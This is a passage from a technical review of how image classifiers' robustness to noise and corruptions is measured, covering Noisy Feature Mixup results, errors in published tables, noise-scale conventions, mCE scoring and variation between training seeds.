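|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 58.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 | 64.6 | 42.0 | 23.5 |
| With white noise | 76.1 | 64.9 | 51.3 | 23.0 | 75.2 | 60.5 | 37.6 |
| Mixup | 80.3 | 62.5 | 43.8 | 16.2 | 72.5 | 54.0 | 33.4 |
| Manifold mixup | 79.7 | 62.1 | 42.8 | 14.8 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 23.8 |
| Noisy Feature Mixup | 80.9 | 72.8 | 62.1 | 34.4 | 80.1 | 72.1 | 55.3 |

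Noisy Feature Mixup has the highest accuracy in every noise column of both tables, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the strength of the noise. On CIFAR-10 it beats ordinary training on noisy images by 1.0 point at σ = 0.1, 4.1 points at σ = 0.2 and 11.8 points at σ = 0.3, so the two methods would have looked nearly equal if tested only at σ = 0.1.

The accuracy curves of two training methods can also cross as noise gets stronger, which a test at a single strength would not show. CutMix has the best clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 table, but under the strongest white noise it is 24 points worse than ordinary training. With salt-and-pepper noise, it is 4.6 points better than ordinary training at γ = 0.02 and slightly worse at γ = 0.1.

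The white-noise columns somewhat favour Noisy Feature Mixup because it trains on a similar kind of noise, with an additive noise level of 0.4 that is nominally above the strongest test noise. The salt-and-pepper columns are therefore more informative, and the method's lead there is still large (18 points over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 at γ = 0.1, and 19 on CIFAR-100).

The noise seems to contribute more to these gains than the blending. When Lim and colleagues varied the parts of the method on CIFAR-100, training with manifold mixup but no noise gave 23.8% accuracy under the strongest white noise tested, training with noise but no blending gave 46.6%, and combining the two gave 55.3%. Doubling both training noise levels raised this to 66.4% and lowered accuracy on clean images only from 80.9% to 80.3%.

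On ImageNet, Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 only once per method. In the ICLR 2022 version of their paper, ordinary training scored 50.1% under white noise at σ = 0.5 and 45.0% under salt-and-pepper noise at γ = 0.15. Noisy Feature Mixup scored 60.1% and 52.3% with α = 0.2, and 60.0% and 54.4% with α = 1.0. A single run is decent evidence for a gap of ten points, but the 0.1-point difference at σ = 0.5 is no evidence that α = 0.2 is better than α = 1.0.

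### Errors in the published tables

The original CIFAR-10 table also has a row for a method called noisy mixup, with 78.9% on clean images, 78.6%, 66.6% and 46.7% under white noise, and 66.6%, 53.4% and 25.9% under salt-and-pepper noise. The noisy mixup row in the CIFAR-100 table has the same seven numbers. The duplicate is in both the preprint and the conference version.

The noisy mixup row for CIFAR-10 almost certainly contains CIFAR-100 results. Its clean accuracy of 78.9% would be strangely low for CIFAR-10. Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), who introduced noisy mixup in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, reported clean accuracies of 94.4% on CIFAR-10 and 72.2% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. The same row also appears in the table where Lim and colleagues vary the parts of their method on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 row is therefore unusable, and quoting it would make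 noisy mixup look far worse than it is.

The name "noisy mixup" is also ambiguous. That third table describes the row as ordinary mixup plus noise injection, whereas Yang and colleagues' method sometimes replaces one of the two images with pure noise and gives the noise its own class, so a CIFAR-10 network has eleven classes instead of ten. In their own test on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, their version averaged 83.6% and ordinary mixup 78.5%.

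In the CIFAR-10 table above, ordinary training and mixup have identical accuracies at γ = 0.04 (76.1%) and γ = 0.1 (55.2%), although they differ in every other column. These are averages of five runs, so two matches could be a coincidence, but a copying mistake seems more likely. The table doesn't show which row would be wrong. A mistake here wouldn't change the main result, because the methods that don't train on noise all score between 54% and 60% at γ = 0.1, so the true value for ordinary training is probably well below 73.3%.

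Some labels are wrong too. The table of variations has the ImageNet table's column headings (σ = 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5), but its numbers match the CIFAR-100 results for σ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Another table gives results for vision transformers, newer networks that process an image as a set of patches, but its caption attributes them to a Wide-ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Readers can catch most of these mistakes by checking whether the clean accuracy is plausible for the dataset and whether the same row appears twice.

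### The scale of σ

A value of σ means little unless the reader knows the scale of the pixel values. Training code usually normalises images before the network sees them: it subtracts each colour channel's mean μ and divides by the channel's standard deviation s. If the tester adds noise after this step, the network receives

$$\frac{x-\mu}{s} + \sigma\varepsilon = \frac{(x + s\sigma\varepsilon) - \mu}{s}$$

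Adding noise of strength σ to an image normalised with standard deviation s is the same as adding noise of strength sσ to the original image. For CIFAR images s is near 0.25, so σ = 0.1 on normalised images equals about 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale. In stored pixel values, that is a typical shift of 6 steps out of 255, compared with 25 if the same σ were applied before normalisation.

Some papers also give the strength as a variance, which is σ². *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) uses "standard deviation" and "variance" for the same number, and reports that a CIFAR network scored about 63% when this number was 0.05. That means σ is 0.05 if the number is a standard deviation, but 0.22, more than four times as strong, if it is a variance. Lim and colleagues write their noise as N(0, σ), although their list of notation defines the second argument as a covariance. Under that definition,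 σ = 0.1 would mean a standard deviation of 0.32.

Their definition of white noise also omits the scale of the pixel values. The table shows what their three strengths would mean on CIFAR-10 if σ is a standard deviation.

| σ in the paper | If added to 0-to-1 pixels | If added to normalised pixels | Ordinary ResNet-18 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10, as in CIFAR-10-C level 5 | 0.025, below level 1 | 90.4 |
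| 0.2 | 0.20, twice level 5 | 0.05, between levels 1 and 2 | 76.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.30, three times level 5 | 0.075, just below level 3 | 56.3 |

The accuracies fit the normalised scale much better. The ordinary Wide ResNet in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* averaged 59.3% on CIFAR-10-C's shot noise and 62.8% on its speckle noise. On a mid-grey pixel, the strength of the shot noise rises from about 0.03 at level 1 to 0.10 at level 5. If Lim and colleagues had used the 0-to-1 scale, their ordinary network would score 90.4% at the level 5 strength, and its average over all five levels would be higher still. On the normalised scale, reading their curve at the five strengths (and extending it in a straight line for the last two) gives an average of about 63%, close to the Wide ResNet's averages.

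Other results support the same conclusion. In *HOLE* (2025), a study of how networks represent images internally, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images to below 63% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. *ReduNet* (2021) reports 85.7% for a ResNet-18 trained on images with this strength of noise, so it would be surprising if a similar network without such training reached 90.4%. For ImageNet, if the noise strengths are read on the 0-to-1 scale, the curve for ordinary training implies an average accuracy of roughly 68% over the five Gaussian strengths of ImageNet-C, but the ordinary Inception v3 discussed earlier averaged 40.3%.

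These comparisons are inexact because the networks and training settings differ, and *HOLE* and *ReduNet* could have scale problems of their own. But gaps of around 30 points are too large for such differences to explain. Judging by the accuracies, Lim and colleagues probably added white noise to normalised images, and their released code could confirm this. If so, their strongest CIFAR-10 noise is slightly weaker than level 3 of CIFAR-10-C, although the bare numbers suggest it is three times as strong as level 5. Their ranking of methods is unaffected because every method was tested with the same noise.

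### Black and white values, colour channels and clipping

γ is a fraction and has no units, but salt-and-pepper noise can still go wrong on normalised images. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. After normalisation, black is −2 and white is 2. A routine that writes 0 and 1 into such an image produces mid-grey and light-grey specks instead of black and white ones, and the test becomes much too easy. Writing 255 into an image whose values run from 0 to 1 makes the opposite mistake, with specks 255 times brighter than white.

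*HOLE* reports a result that is worth checking. Its ResNet-50 scored 10.0% under salt-and-pepper noise at a density of 0.10, which is what a network scores on CIFAR-10 if it gives every image the same label. It also scored 10.0% under Poisson noise. Lim and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 scored 55.2% at the same nominal salt-and-pepper density. A vision transformer in *HOLE* scored 62.0%, down from 96.0% on clean images, so a gross error in the noisy images is unlikely unless the two networks had separate preprocessing. Part of the difference between the ResNet and transformer designs is probably real, because an ordinary vision transformer in Lim and colleagues' tests scored 74.6% at γ = 0.12, a higher density than their ResNet-18 faced when it scored 55.2%.

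Colour handling also matters because noise applied to separate colour values alters nearly three times as many pixels as whole-pixel noise at the same γ. Lim and colleagues' formula indexes pixels by row and column but not by colour channel, which suggests but does not confirm that they used whole-pixel noise. Their results are consistent with this. The ordinary Wide ResNet averaged 53.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C's impulse noise, which alters colour values separately, while Lim and colleagues' curve for ordinary training averages about 79% at the same five values of γ. Whole-pixel noise could explain much of this gap, but so could specks that are not fully black and white.

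Clipping has a smaller effect. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) describes its procedure in unusual detail, with σ running from 0.004 (about one brightness step in a stored image) to 1 and pixel values clipped to the range 0 to 1. On a black pixel, clipping cancels every negative draw, which halves the mean squared change. Without clipping, very dark and very bright areas get the full noise, and some values fall outside the range a camera could record. The formula in Lim and colleagues' paper has no clipping step.

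The same 2020 paper shows that the number of classes shifts the whole curve of accuracy against noise strength. Its networks only distinguished airplanes from cars, and noise up to σ = 0.125 did not affect their accuracy. The ten-class networks in the tests above had already lost a lot of accuracy at that noise level.

A tester also has to decide which images to count. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Defective Convolutional Networks*, counted only images that the network had classified correctly before they added Gaussian noise, so that differences in clean accuracy would not affect the comparison. This gives higher scores than counting every image, especially on hard datasets, so the two kinds of score don't belong in the same table. The 23.5% for ordinary training on CIFAR-100 at σ = 0.3 would become as much as 31%, because the network classified only 76.9% of the clean images correctly.

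### One noise draw or several

One noise draw per image is normally enough. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) covers networks that add Gaussian noise to each image before classifying it. The experiments used one draw per image to save time, and accuracy over the whole test set was still stable. This agrees with the earlier result that, with 10,000 test images, the standard deviation of accuracy across draws is at most 0.5 percentage points.

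Reusing the same random draw at every noise strength prevents differences between draws from putting small bumps in the curve. For white noise, the tester can draw ε once for each image and multiply it by each σ. For salt-and-pepper noise, the tester can keep the same random number u for each pixel, so that all the pixels changed at γ = 0.02 are also changed at γ = 0.04.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether noise inside a network makes it more robust, mainly on small grey images of clothing. They ran each experiment ten times, with new initial weights each time, and generated new test images whenever the corruption or attack involved chance. Their 95% intervals therefore combine variation from training with variation from the test noise. This is sensible for predicting how a newly trained network would do on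 new noisy images, but less useful for finding the source of the variation, which requires changing the training seed and the noise draw separately.

### A sweep over training noise and test noise

Sweeps over noise settings remain common. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, from January 2026, varies both the strength of the noise and the share of training images that contain it. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise in 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images, and repeated every setting ten times. They then tested each network on clean images and on a test set with the same noise in every image.

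A network trained only on clean images scored about 25% on images with salt-and-pepper noise at γ = 0.2. Adding the noise to 10 to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, and adding it to more images brought little further gain. Accuracy on clean images fell from around 92% for networks trained with the mildest noise to 91% for those trained with the strongest. With Gaussian noise, accuracy also improved greatly when only 5% of the training images were noisy, although it stayed lower at σ = 0.5.

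These results are encouraging for anyone who knows what noise to expect. However, the test noise always had the same type and strength as the training noise, so the curves do not show how well a network trained at γ = 0.05 would perform at γ = 0.2. A standard sweep, which tests one trained network at every strength, would measure this with almost no extra computation.

The paper also does not specify the scale of σ. Its preprocessing includes normalisation, so σ = 0.5 could mean 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, or roughly 0.125 on that scale if the noise was added after normalisation. The 0-to-1 scale is more likely because the researchers set the Gaussian strengths by eye.

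### Sweeps, published files and NoisyMix

A sweep is the better test when the tester cares about one kind of noise. An engineer who has measured a particular camera's noise can test at exactly that strength, even if it falls above or between the published levels. The full curves also show changes in ranking that an average would hide, such as the one between CutMix and ordinary training.

Noise sweep results are hard to compare across papers, since two sweeps at "σ = 0.1" can differ fourfold in strength. A sweep of two noises also doesn't test blur, fog or compression.

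Published files make the scale clear, but researchers can still choose which corruptions to report. Lim and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10-C and averaged the results over six corruptions: Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise, snow and JPEG compression. Four of the six are noise, compared with three of the benchmark's 15 main corruptions. Noisy Feature Mixup did best on the four noises and about as well as the other methods on the other two corruptions, so averaging over these six favors the method.

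Several of the same researchers later ran the full benchmark in *NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022), which combined Noisy Feature Mixup with AugMix, an existing method that blends an image with randomly rotated, shifted or otherwise altered versions of itself. NoisyMix applies the noisy blending to both the original images and their AugMix versions. It also adds a penalty to the training objective, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities for the two differ. This discourages the network from changing its answer when an image changes in ways that don't affect its label.

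Erichson and colleagues tested NoisyMix on all 15 main corruptions at all five levels of CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. They report that it improved accuracy on ImageNet-C by over 4% compared with AugMix, with similar accuracy on clean images. These results are stronger evidence of general robustness than the original sweeps, because 12 of the 15 corruptions are not noise.

Using the standard files also made the result easier to build on. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses NoisyMix as one of its starting points and reports average accuracy over the same 15 corruptions and five levels, with the same two network designs that Erichson and colleagues used on CIFAR. Readers can compare the two papers' CIFAR results without working out how strong the noise was.

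## Turning many accuracies into one score

A model tested on the 15 main corruptions at five severity levels gets 75 accuracies, plus one for clean images. Readers can't easily compare two models across 75 pairs of numbers, so most papers reduce each model's accuracies to a single score. Papers calculate this score in several ways, and the choice of method sometimes changes which of two models ranks as more robust.

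### Plain averages

Let A be the accuracy in percent on corruption c at severity level s, and let E = 100 − A be the error. The simplest score is the plain average, or corruption accuracy:

$$\bar A = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{c,s}$$

Every condition contains the same number of images, so the average accuracy across conditions is the share of all corrupted test images that the model classifies correctly. Some papers report the average error instead, which is 100 minus the average accuracy in percent.

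The 75 conditions have equal weight, so categories with more corruptions count for more. The main list has three kinds of noise and four each of blur, weather and digital corruptions, so noise makes up 20% of the score and each other category about 27%.

### Corruption error and mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to put them on a more comparable footing. They divide a model's total error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an influential ImageNet network from 2012. The result is the corruption error (CE), and its average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error:

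$$\mathrm{CE}_c = 100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\mathrm{CE}_c$$

AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption by definition, and a lower score means fewer errors. The table gives the published results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The third column is the product of the first two and gives the network's actual error. The last column gives a related score, explained below.

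| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 | 110 |
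| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 | 89 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 55 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 47 | 132 |
| **Average** | 78.9 | 76.9 | 61 | 105.0 |

The 15 corruption errors add up to 1,153, so their mean is 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, and rounding in the individual values could explain the difference. Papers usually write mCE with a percent sign, so it is easy to mistake for the percentage of corrupted images the model gets wrong. For the ResNet-50, that percentage is about 61%.

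Dividing by AlexNet's error gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handled well. Reducing a model's error on brightness by one percentage point lowers its mCE by 0.12, while the same improvement on impulse noise lowers it by only 0.07. In a plain average of errors, either improvement would lower the score by 0.07.

This reweighting could reverse the order of two models, but it seems to matter little in practice. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) lists the corruption errors of eight versions of a ResNet-50, most of which differ only in how they were trained. Converting these errors back to ordinary errors and averaging them ranks all eight versions in the same order as the mCE does, even two with mCEs of 73.3 and 73.4.

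The choice of AlexNet is also somewhat arbitrary. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any reference model could be used, even an imaginary one that gets every image wrong, in which case the mCE becomes the plain average error.

Most CIFAR papers don't use a reference model. *AugMix*, an early example, divides by AlexNet's error on ImageNet-C but reports plain average error on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Hendrycks and colleagues explain the difference only by saying that they follow convention on ImageNet. A likely reason is that Hendrycks and Dietterich published AlexNet's errors for ImageNet-C, which gave everyone the same divisors, but their paper has no such list for CIFAR. Plain error is also easier to understand. Averaged over four network designs, AugMix training cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%, and on CIFAR-100-C from 55.6% to 38.3%.

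### Relative mCE and other measures of loss

A model can do well on corrupted images simply because it does well on all images. To separate the two, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative corruption error, which compares how much the two networks' errors rise above their clean errors:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = 100\times\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{c,s}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

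The relative mCE is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. The formula in their paper has no inner brackets, so a reader could take it to subtract the clean error only once, but the published results match subtracting it at every level. Under Gaussian noise, the ResNet-50's average error rises from 23.9% to about 70.9%, or 47.0 points, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%, or 45.1 points. As a percentage, the ratio of these increases is 104, as published. Subtracting the clean error only once would give 83.

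AlexNet has a worse mCE than ResNet (100 against 76.7) but a better relative mCE (100 against 105.0). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from such results that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed between the two networks, and that ResNet's lower mCE came mostly from better general accuracy.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the relative score depends heavily on a few corruptions. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points and brightness by 13, compared with 49 for impulse noise. The relative score divides by these increases, so modest differences between networks are magnified where AlexNet's increase is small. Without elastic transformation and JPEG compression, the ResNet-50's relative mCE would be 99.8, almost the same as AlexNet's. SqueezeNet, a small network in the same comparison, has a relative CE of 229 on JPEG compression, and that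 one result raises its relative mCE from about 110 to 118.

Another way to measure loss is to divide accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy, which gives the share of clean accuracy the model keeps. The table compares this share with the loss in percentage points for three pairs of models. Models A and B are invented. The two Wide ResNets come from the CIFAR-10 results in *AugMix*, and one of them had adversarial training.

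| Model | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) | Loss (points) | Clean accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25 | 20 | 78.9 |
| B | 10 | 27 | 17 | 81.1 |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary | 5.2 | 26.9 | 21.7 | 77.1 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial | 17.1 | 26.2 | 9.1 | 89.0 |
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 78.9 | 35.4 | 37 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 61 | 37 | 51 |

Model A has the lower error on corrupted images. Model B loses less accuracy under corruption, but only because its error on clean images is higher, so the smaller loss is no reason to use it. If a share p of the images are corrupted, A's error is 5 + 20p and B's is 10 + 17p, so A makes fewer mistakes at every value of p from 0 to 1.

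The Wide ResNets are a real and more extreme example. Adversarial training cut the accuracy lost to corruption from 21.7 points to 9.1, but the two networks misclassify almost the same share of corrupted images. Nearly all of the difference comes from the adversarially trained network's much higher error on clean images, so the smaller loss is little evidence of greater robustness.

AlexNet loses slightly fewer points of accuracy than the ResNet-50, but it started with only 56.5 and keeps 37% of them, while the ResNet-50 keeps 51%. Whether robustness "in itself" improved between these networks therefore depends on whether one measures the loss as a difference or a ratio, and neither is obviously right.

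Measures of loss are still useful for understanding where an improvement comes from. ResNeXt-50, a later design, has a clean error of 22.9%, only one point below the ResNet-50's, but its mCE is 68.2 and its relative mCE is 88.6. Both scores are much lower than the ResNet-50's, so better accuracy in general can't explain much of the gain. For choosing a model, clean and corrupted error side by side are more informative than any measure of loss.

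### Conventions in recent papers

Researchers still score these benchmarks in different ways. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks whose units communicate through discrete pulses, reports accuracy at each severity level, so the same network can be scored under several conventions. The table does this for two of the paper's non-spiking networks. All figures are percentages averaged over 19 corruptions.

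| Score | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.8 | 76.1 |
| Accuracy, levels 1 to 5 | 84.7 | 40.9 |
| Accuracy, levels 1 to 4 | 87.4 | 46.2 |
| Accuracy, level 5 only | 73.9 | 19.4 |
| Average error, levels 1 to 5 | 15.3 | 59.2 |
| Clean accuracy kept, levels 1 to 5 | 88.4 | 53.7 |

The choice of severity levels alone changes the CIFAR-10-C result by up to 13.5 points and the ImageNet-C result by almost 27. Most new training methods improve accuracy by less than that.

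Researchers working on test-time adaptation, where a model keeps adjusting to the unlabelled images it receives, often test only at level 5. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this and averages over 15 corruptions. Testing only level 5 takes a fifth of the computation of testing all five levels, and it concentrates on the images where models have most to gain. But it leaves out mild corruption, which may be far more common in use, so researchers could fail to notice that a method helps with badly corrupted images but harms slightly noisy ones.

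It can also lead to bad comparisons. In one of their CIFAR-10-C tests, a ResNet-50 with a popular adaptation method scored 77.1%. The comparable figure is the 73.9% at level 5, though even this comparison is rough because the networks and the lists of corruptions differ. Comparing the 77.1% with the 84.7% in the table above would make it look poor.

*SwordBench* leaves out level 5 instead. That is reasonable for a benchmark that tests whether researchers can remove the effect of a corruption from a network's internal representation of an image. But an average over levels 1 to 4 is an incomplete measure of robustness, because it doesn't show whether a model's accuracy collapses at level 5. The benchmark also uses only ten ImageNet classes, and its main results cover only shot noise and frosted glass blur, so its numbers aren't comparable with ordinary ImageNet-C scores.

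Zhang and colleagues average over all 19 corruptions, while most papers use the main 15. This probably has little effect on the average. AlexNet's average error on ImageNet-C is 78.9% over the main 15 and 78.1% over all 19, because the four extra corruptions are slightly easier for it. The bigger concern is that a researcher may have used the extra four to choose a method's settings, as Hendrycks and Dietterich intended. A score over all 19 would then include corruptions the method was tuned on.

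Zhang and colleagues' main measure of robustness is "Score", the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps on corrupted images. They also report corrupted accuracy, and the two measures sometimes rank networks differently. On ImageNet-C, their ordinary ResNet-34 looks more robust by Score than their ResNet-50 (54.2% against 53.7%), but the ResNet-50 classifies more images correctly, both corrupted (40.9% against 39.7%) and clean.

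The name mCE is ambiguous because some CIFAR papers use it for a plain average error. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) write in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* that they follow "the standard mCE protocol" on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C this phrase would imply dividing by AlexNet's error, but on CIFAR-10-C it could mean either a plain average or one normalized by a reference network's error. The two calculations give very different results. If a reference network had a 40% error on every corruption, a model with a plain average error of 27% would have a normalized mCE of 67.5.

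If a paper also gives the average accuracy over the same corruptions and levels, readers can tell which one it used. When that accuracy and the "mCE" add up to 100, the mCE is a plain error.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

Any average can hide a large gain on some corruptions and a loss on others. Suppose a new training method raises accuracy by 30 points on each of the three noise corruptions and lowers it by 7 points on each of the other 12. The gains add up to 90 points and the losses to 84, so average accuracy rises by 0.4 points. A paper could truthfully report this as a small improvement in robustness, even though the method lowers accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions.

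Real methods show the same pattern. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise greatly improved accuracy on the other noise corruptions in CIFAR-10-C but greatly reduced it on fog.

Hendrycks and colleagues report a milder case on ImageNet-C. They combined AugMix with Stylized ImageNet, a set of training images repainted in other visual styles. Compared with AugMix alone, the combination lowered the mCE from 68.4 to 64.9 and the corruption error on each of the three noise corruptions by 4 to 6 points. But corruption error on zoom blur rose from 66 to 72, so the network misclassified about 5 more images in every 100, and clean error rose from 22.4% to 25.2%. Someone choosing a model for a camera that moves quickly towards its subject might well prefer AugMix alone, despite its higher mCE.

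Averaging over corruption types can expose a problem that a test on noise alone would miss. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried removing noise from images before passing them to a ResNet-50, estimating the noise in each image so that clean images would stay nearly unchanged. The mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They attribute the increase to the filter slightly blurring images with other types of corruption, which outweighed the gains on noise.

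A preprocessing step that evens out local contrast worked better. After a little more training on images processed this way, the network's mCE fell to 74.5, with slight gains on nearly all corruptions. An improvement spread this widely is better evidence of general robustness than an equal one that comes from noise corruptions alone, but a reader who sees only the mCE can't tell which occurred.

Averages over severity levels can hide a reversal too. On CIFAR-10-C, one of Zhang and colleagues' spiking networks averages 85.4% accuracy and an older design 85.2%, but the older design leads at level 5, 75.1% to 74.7%. Gaps this small may be due to random variation in training. The crossing curves of CutMix and ordinary training are a clearer example.

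### Tables, curves and the worst corruption

A per-corruption table is most important when the training method adds noise, blur or anything else that resembles part of the test, because the gains are likely to be concentrated on the corruptions similar to those used in training. The table is also needed to support any claim that a method improves robustness in general. It has fifteen numbers per model, so it fits easily in an appendix.

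Some papers summarise the table with a standard deviation across corruptions. Zhang and colleagues report one at each level, and for their ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C it rises from 6.2 points at level 1 to 15.8 at level 5. So the 73.9% average at level 5 describes few individual corruptions well. This standard deviation is easy to mistake for the variation between training runs, because papers often write both in the same way.

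Plotting accuracy against severity is useful when models have similar average scores or when users expect a particular amount of damage. The curves also show whether a gain comes from mildly corrupted images or badly corrupted ones, and these gains may matter to different users.

The worst corruption matters when one kind of failure is enough to make a system unusable. An outdoor camera that works in rain and snow but not in fog isn't much use in a foggy place. The score is the lowest of the 15 accuracies, each averaged over the five levels:

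$$A_{\text{worst}} = \min_{c}\ \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}A_{c,s}$$

A worst-case score should come from ordinary accuracy, not corruption error. For the ResNet-50 above, frosted glass blur has the highest corruption error, at 89, but impulse noise causes the most mistakes, with an error of about 77% compared with 74% for the blur. The worst case also depends on how strong the benchmark's designers made each corruption, so it is a poor basis for ranking models in general. Papers should name the corruption alongside the score so that readers can judge whether it is relevant to them.

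If a paper publishes all 75 accuracies and the clean accuracy, for instance in a small data file, readers can compute whichever score they need. Even the 15 corruption errors are enough to catch some mistakes. The text of *AugMix* gives an mCE of 64.1 for AugMix combined with Stylized ImageNet, while its table gives 64.9. The 15 values in that row average 64.9, so the number in the text is wrong.

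## How far results move when only the training seed changes

A corruption score describes one trained network. Training again with a different seed gives another network and another score. The two networks usually have almost the same clean accuracy, but their accuracy on some corruptions can differ by several percentage points.

### Why the same code produces different networks

Neural network training is extremely sensitive to small changes. Jordan trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks from the same seed, but multiplied a single weight in one of them by 1.001 at the start. After 128 epochs (passes through the training images), the two networks gave different labels to 5.14% of the test images on average. Networks trained from different seeds differed on 5.19%. The altered weight slightly changes the first update, and the difference grows as it affects every later update.

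Jordan was repeating an experiment from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. That paper also found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied by a similar amount between runs whether training lasted 50 epochs or 2,000.

Jordan also varied the initial weights, data order and augmentation separately. After one epoch, varying only one of them gave 25 to 40% less variation than varying all three. After 64 epochs, varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 percentage points across 4,000 runs, and varying all three gave 0.160. So the three runs in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, which used the same data order by mistake, may still have shown most of the true spread, though that model is very different from a CIFAR classifier.

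### How much clean accuracy varies

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds for 30 seconds each, and with 500 seeds for one minute each. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet with 50 seeds each. Two of the networks were pretrained on unlabeled images (self-supervised training).

| Training | Runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
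|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, long | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet, self-supervised vision transformer | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

Picard worries most about the 1.82-point gap between the best and worst short runs, which is as large as many published improvements. Researchers who try many small variations of a method are also trying many seeds, and journals and conferences tend to publish the best results.

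However, the gap between the best and worst runs depends heavily on the number of runs. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the extremes of 10,000 runs should lie about 7.7 standard deviations apart, or 1.8 points here. For 50 runs, the expected gap is 4.5 standard deviations, or 0.45 points for the first ResNet-50, and Picard measured 0.44. The extremes are therefore about as far apart as chance predicts, and the standard deviation is more useful than the gap between them. Picard notes that the CIFAR-10 networks were less accurate than the best of their time, and that the ImageNet figures probably understate the variation because all runs of a model began from the same pretrained weights.

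For clean images, Jordan's experiments are strong evidence against Picard's further conclusion that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan trained 60,000 CIFAR-10 networks for 64 epochs each and split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their advantage on the first half came almost entirely from luck with those particular images.

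The earlier formula for noise draws also gives the size of this luck. Here pᵢ is the share of training runs that classify image i correctly, and the formula assumes that an error on one image makes errors on the others no more or less likely. For Jordan's networks it gives 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess comes from real differences in quality, and Jordan estimates their size by subtracting one variance from the other:

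$$\sigma_{\text{real}}^2 = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(\sigma_{\text{test}}^2 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)\right)$$

The estimated standard deviation is only 0.033 points, which means the fully trained networks would be almost equally accurate if tested on an unlimited supply of images. After four epochs of training the estimate is 0.52 points, so the finding applies only to networks that have finished training.

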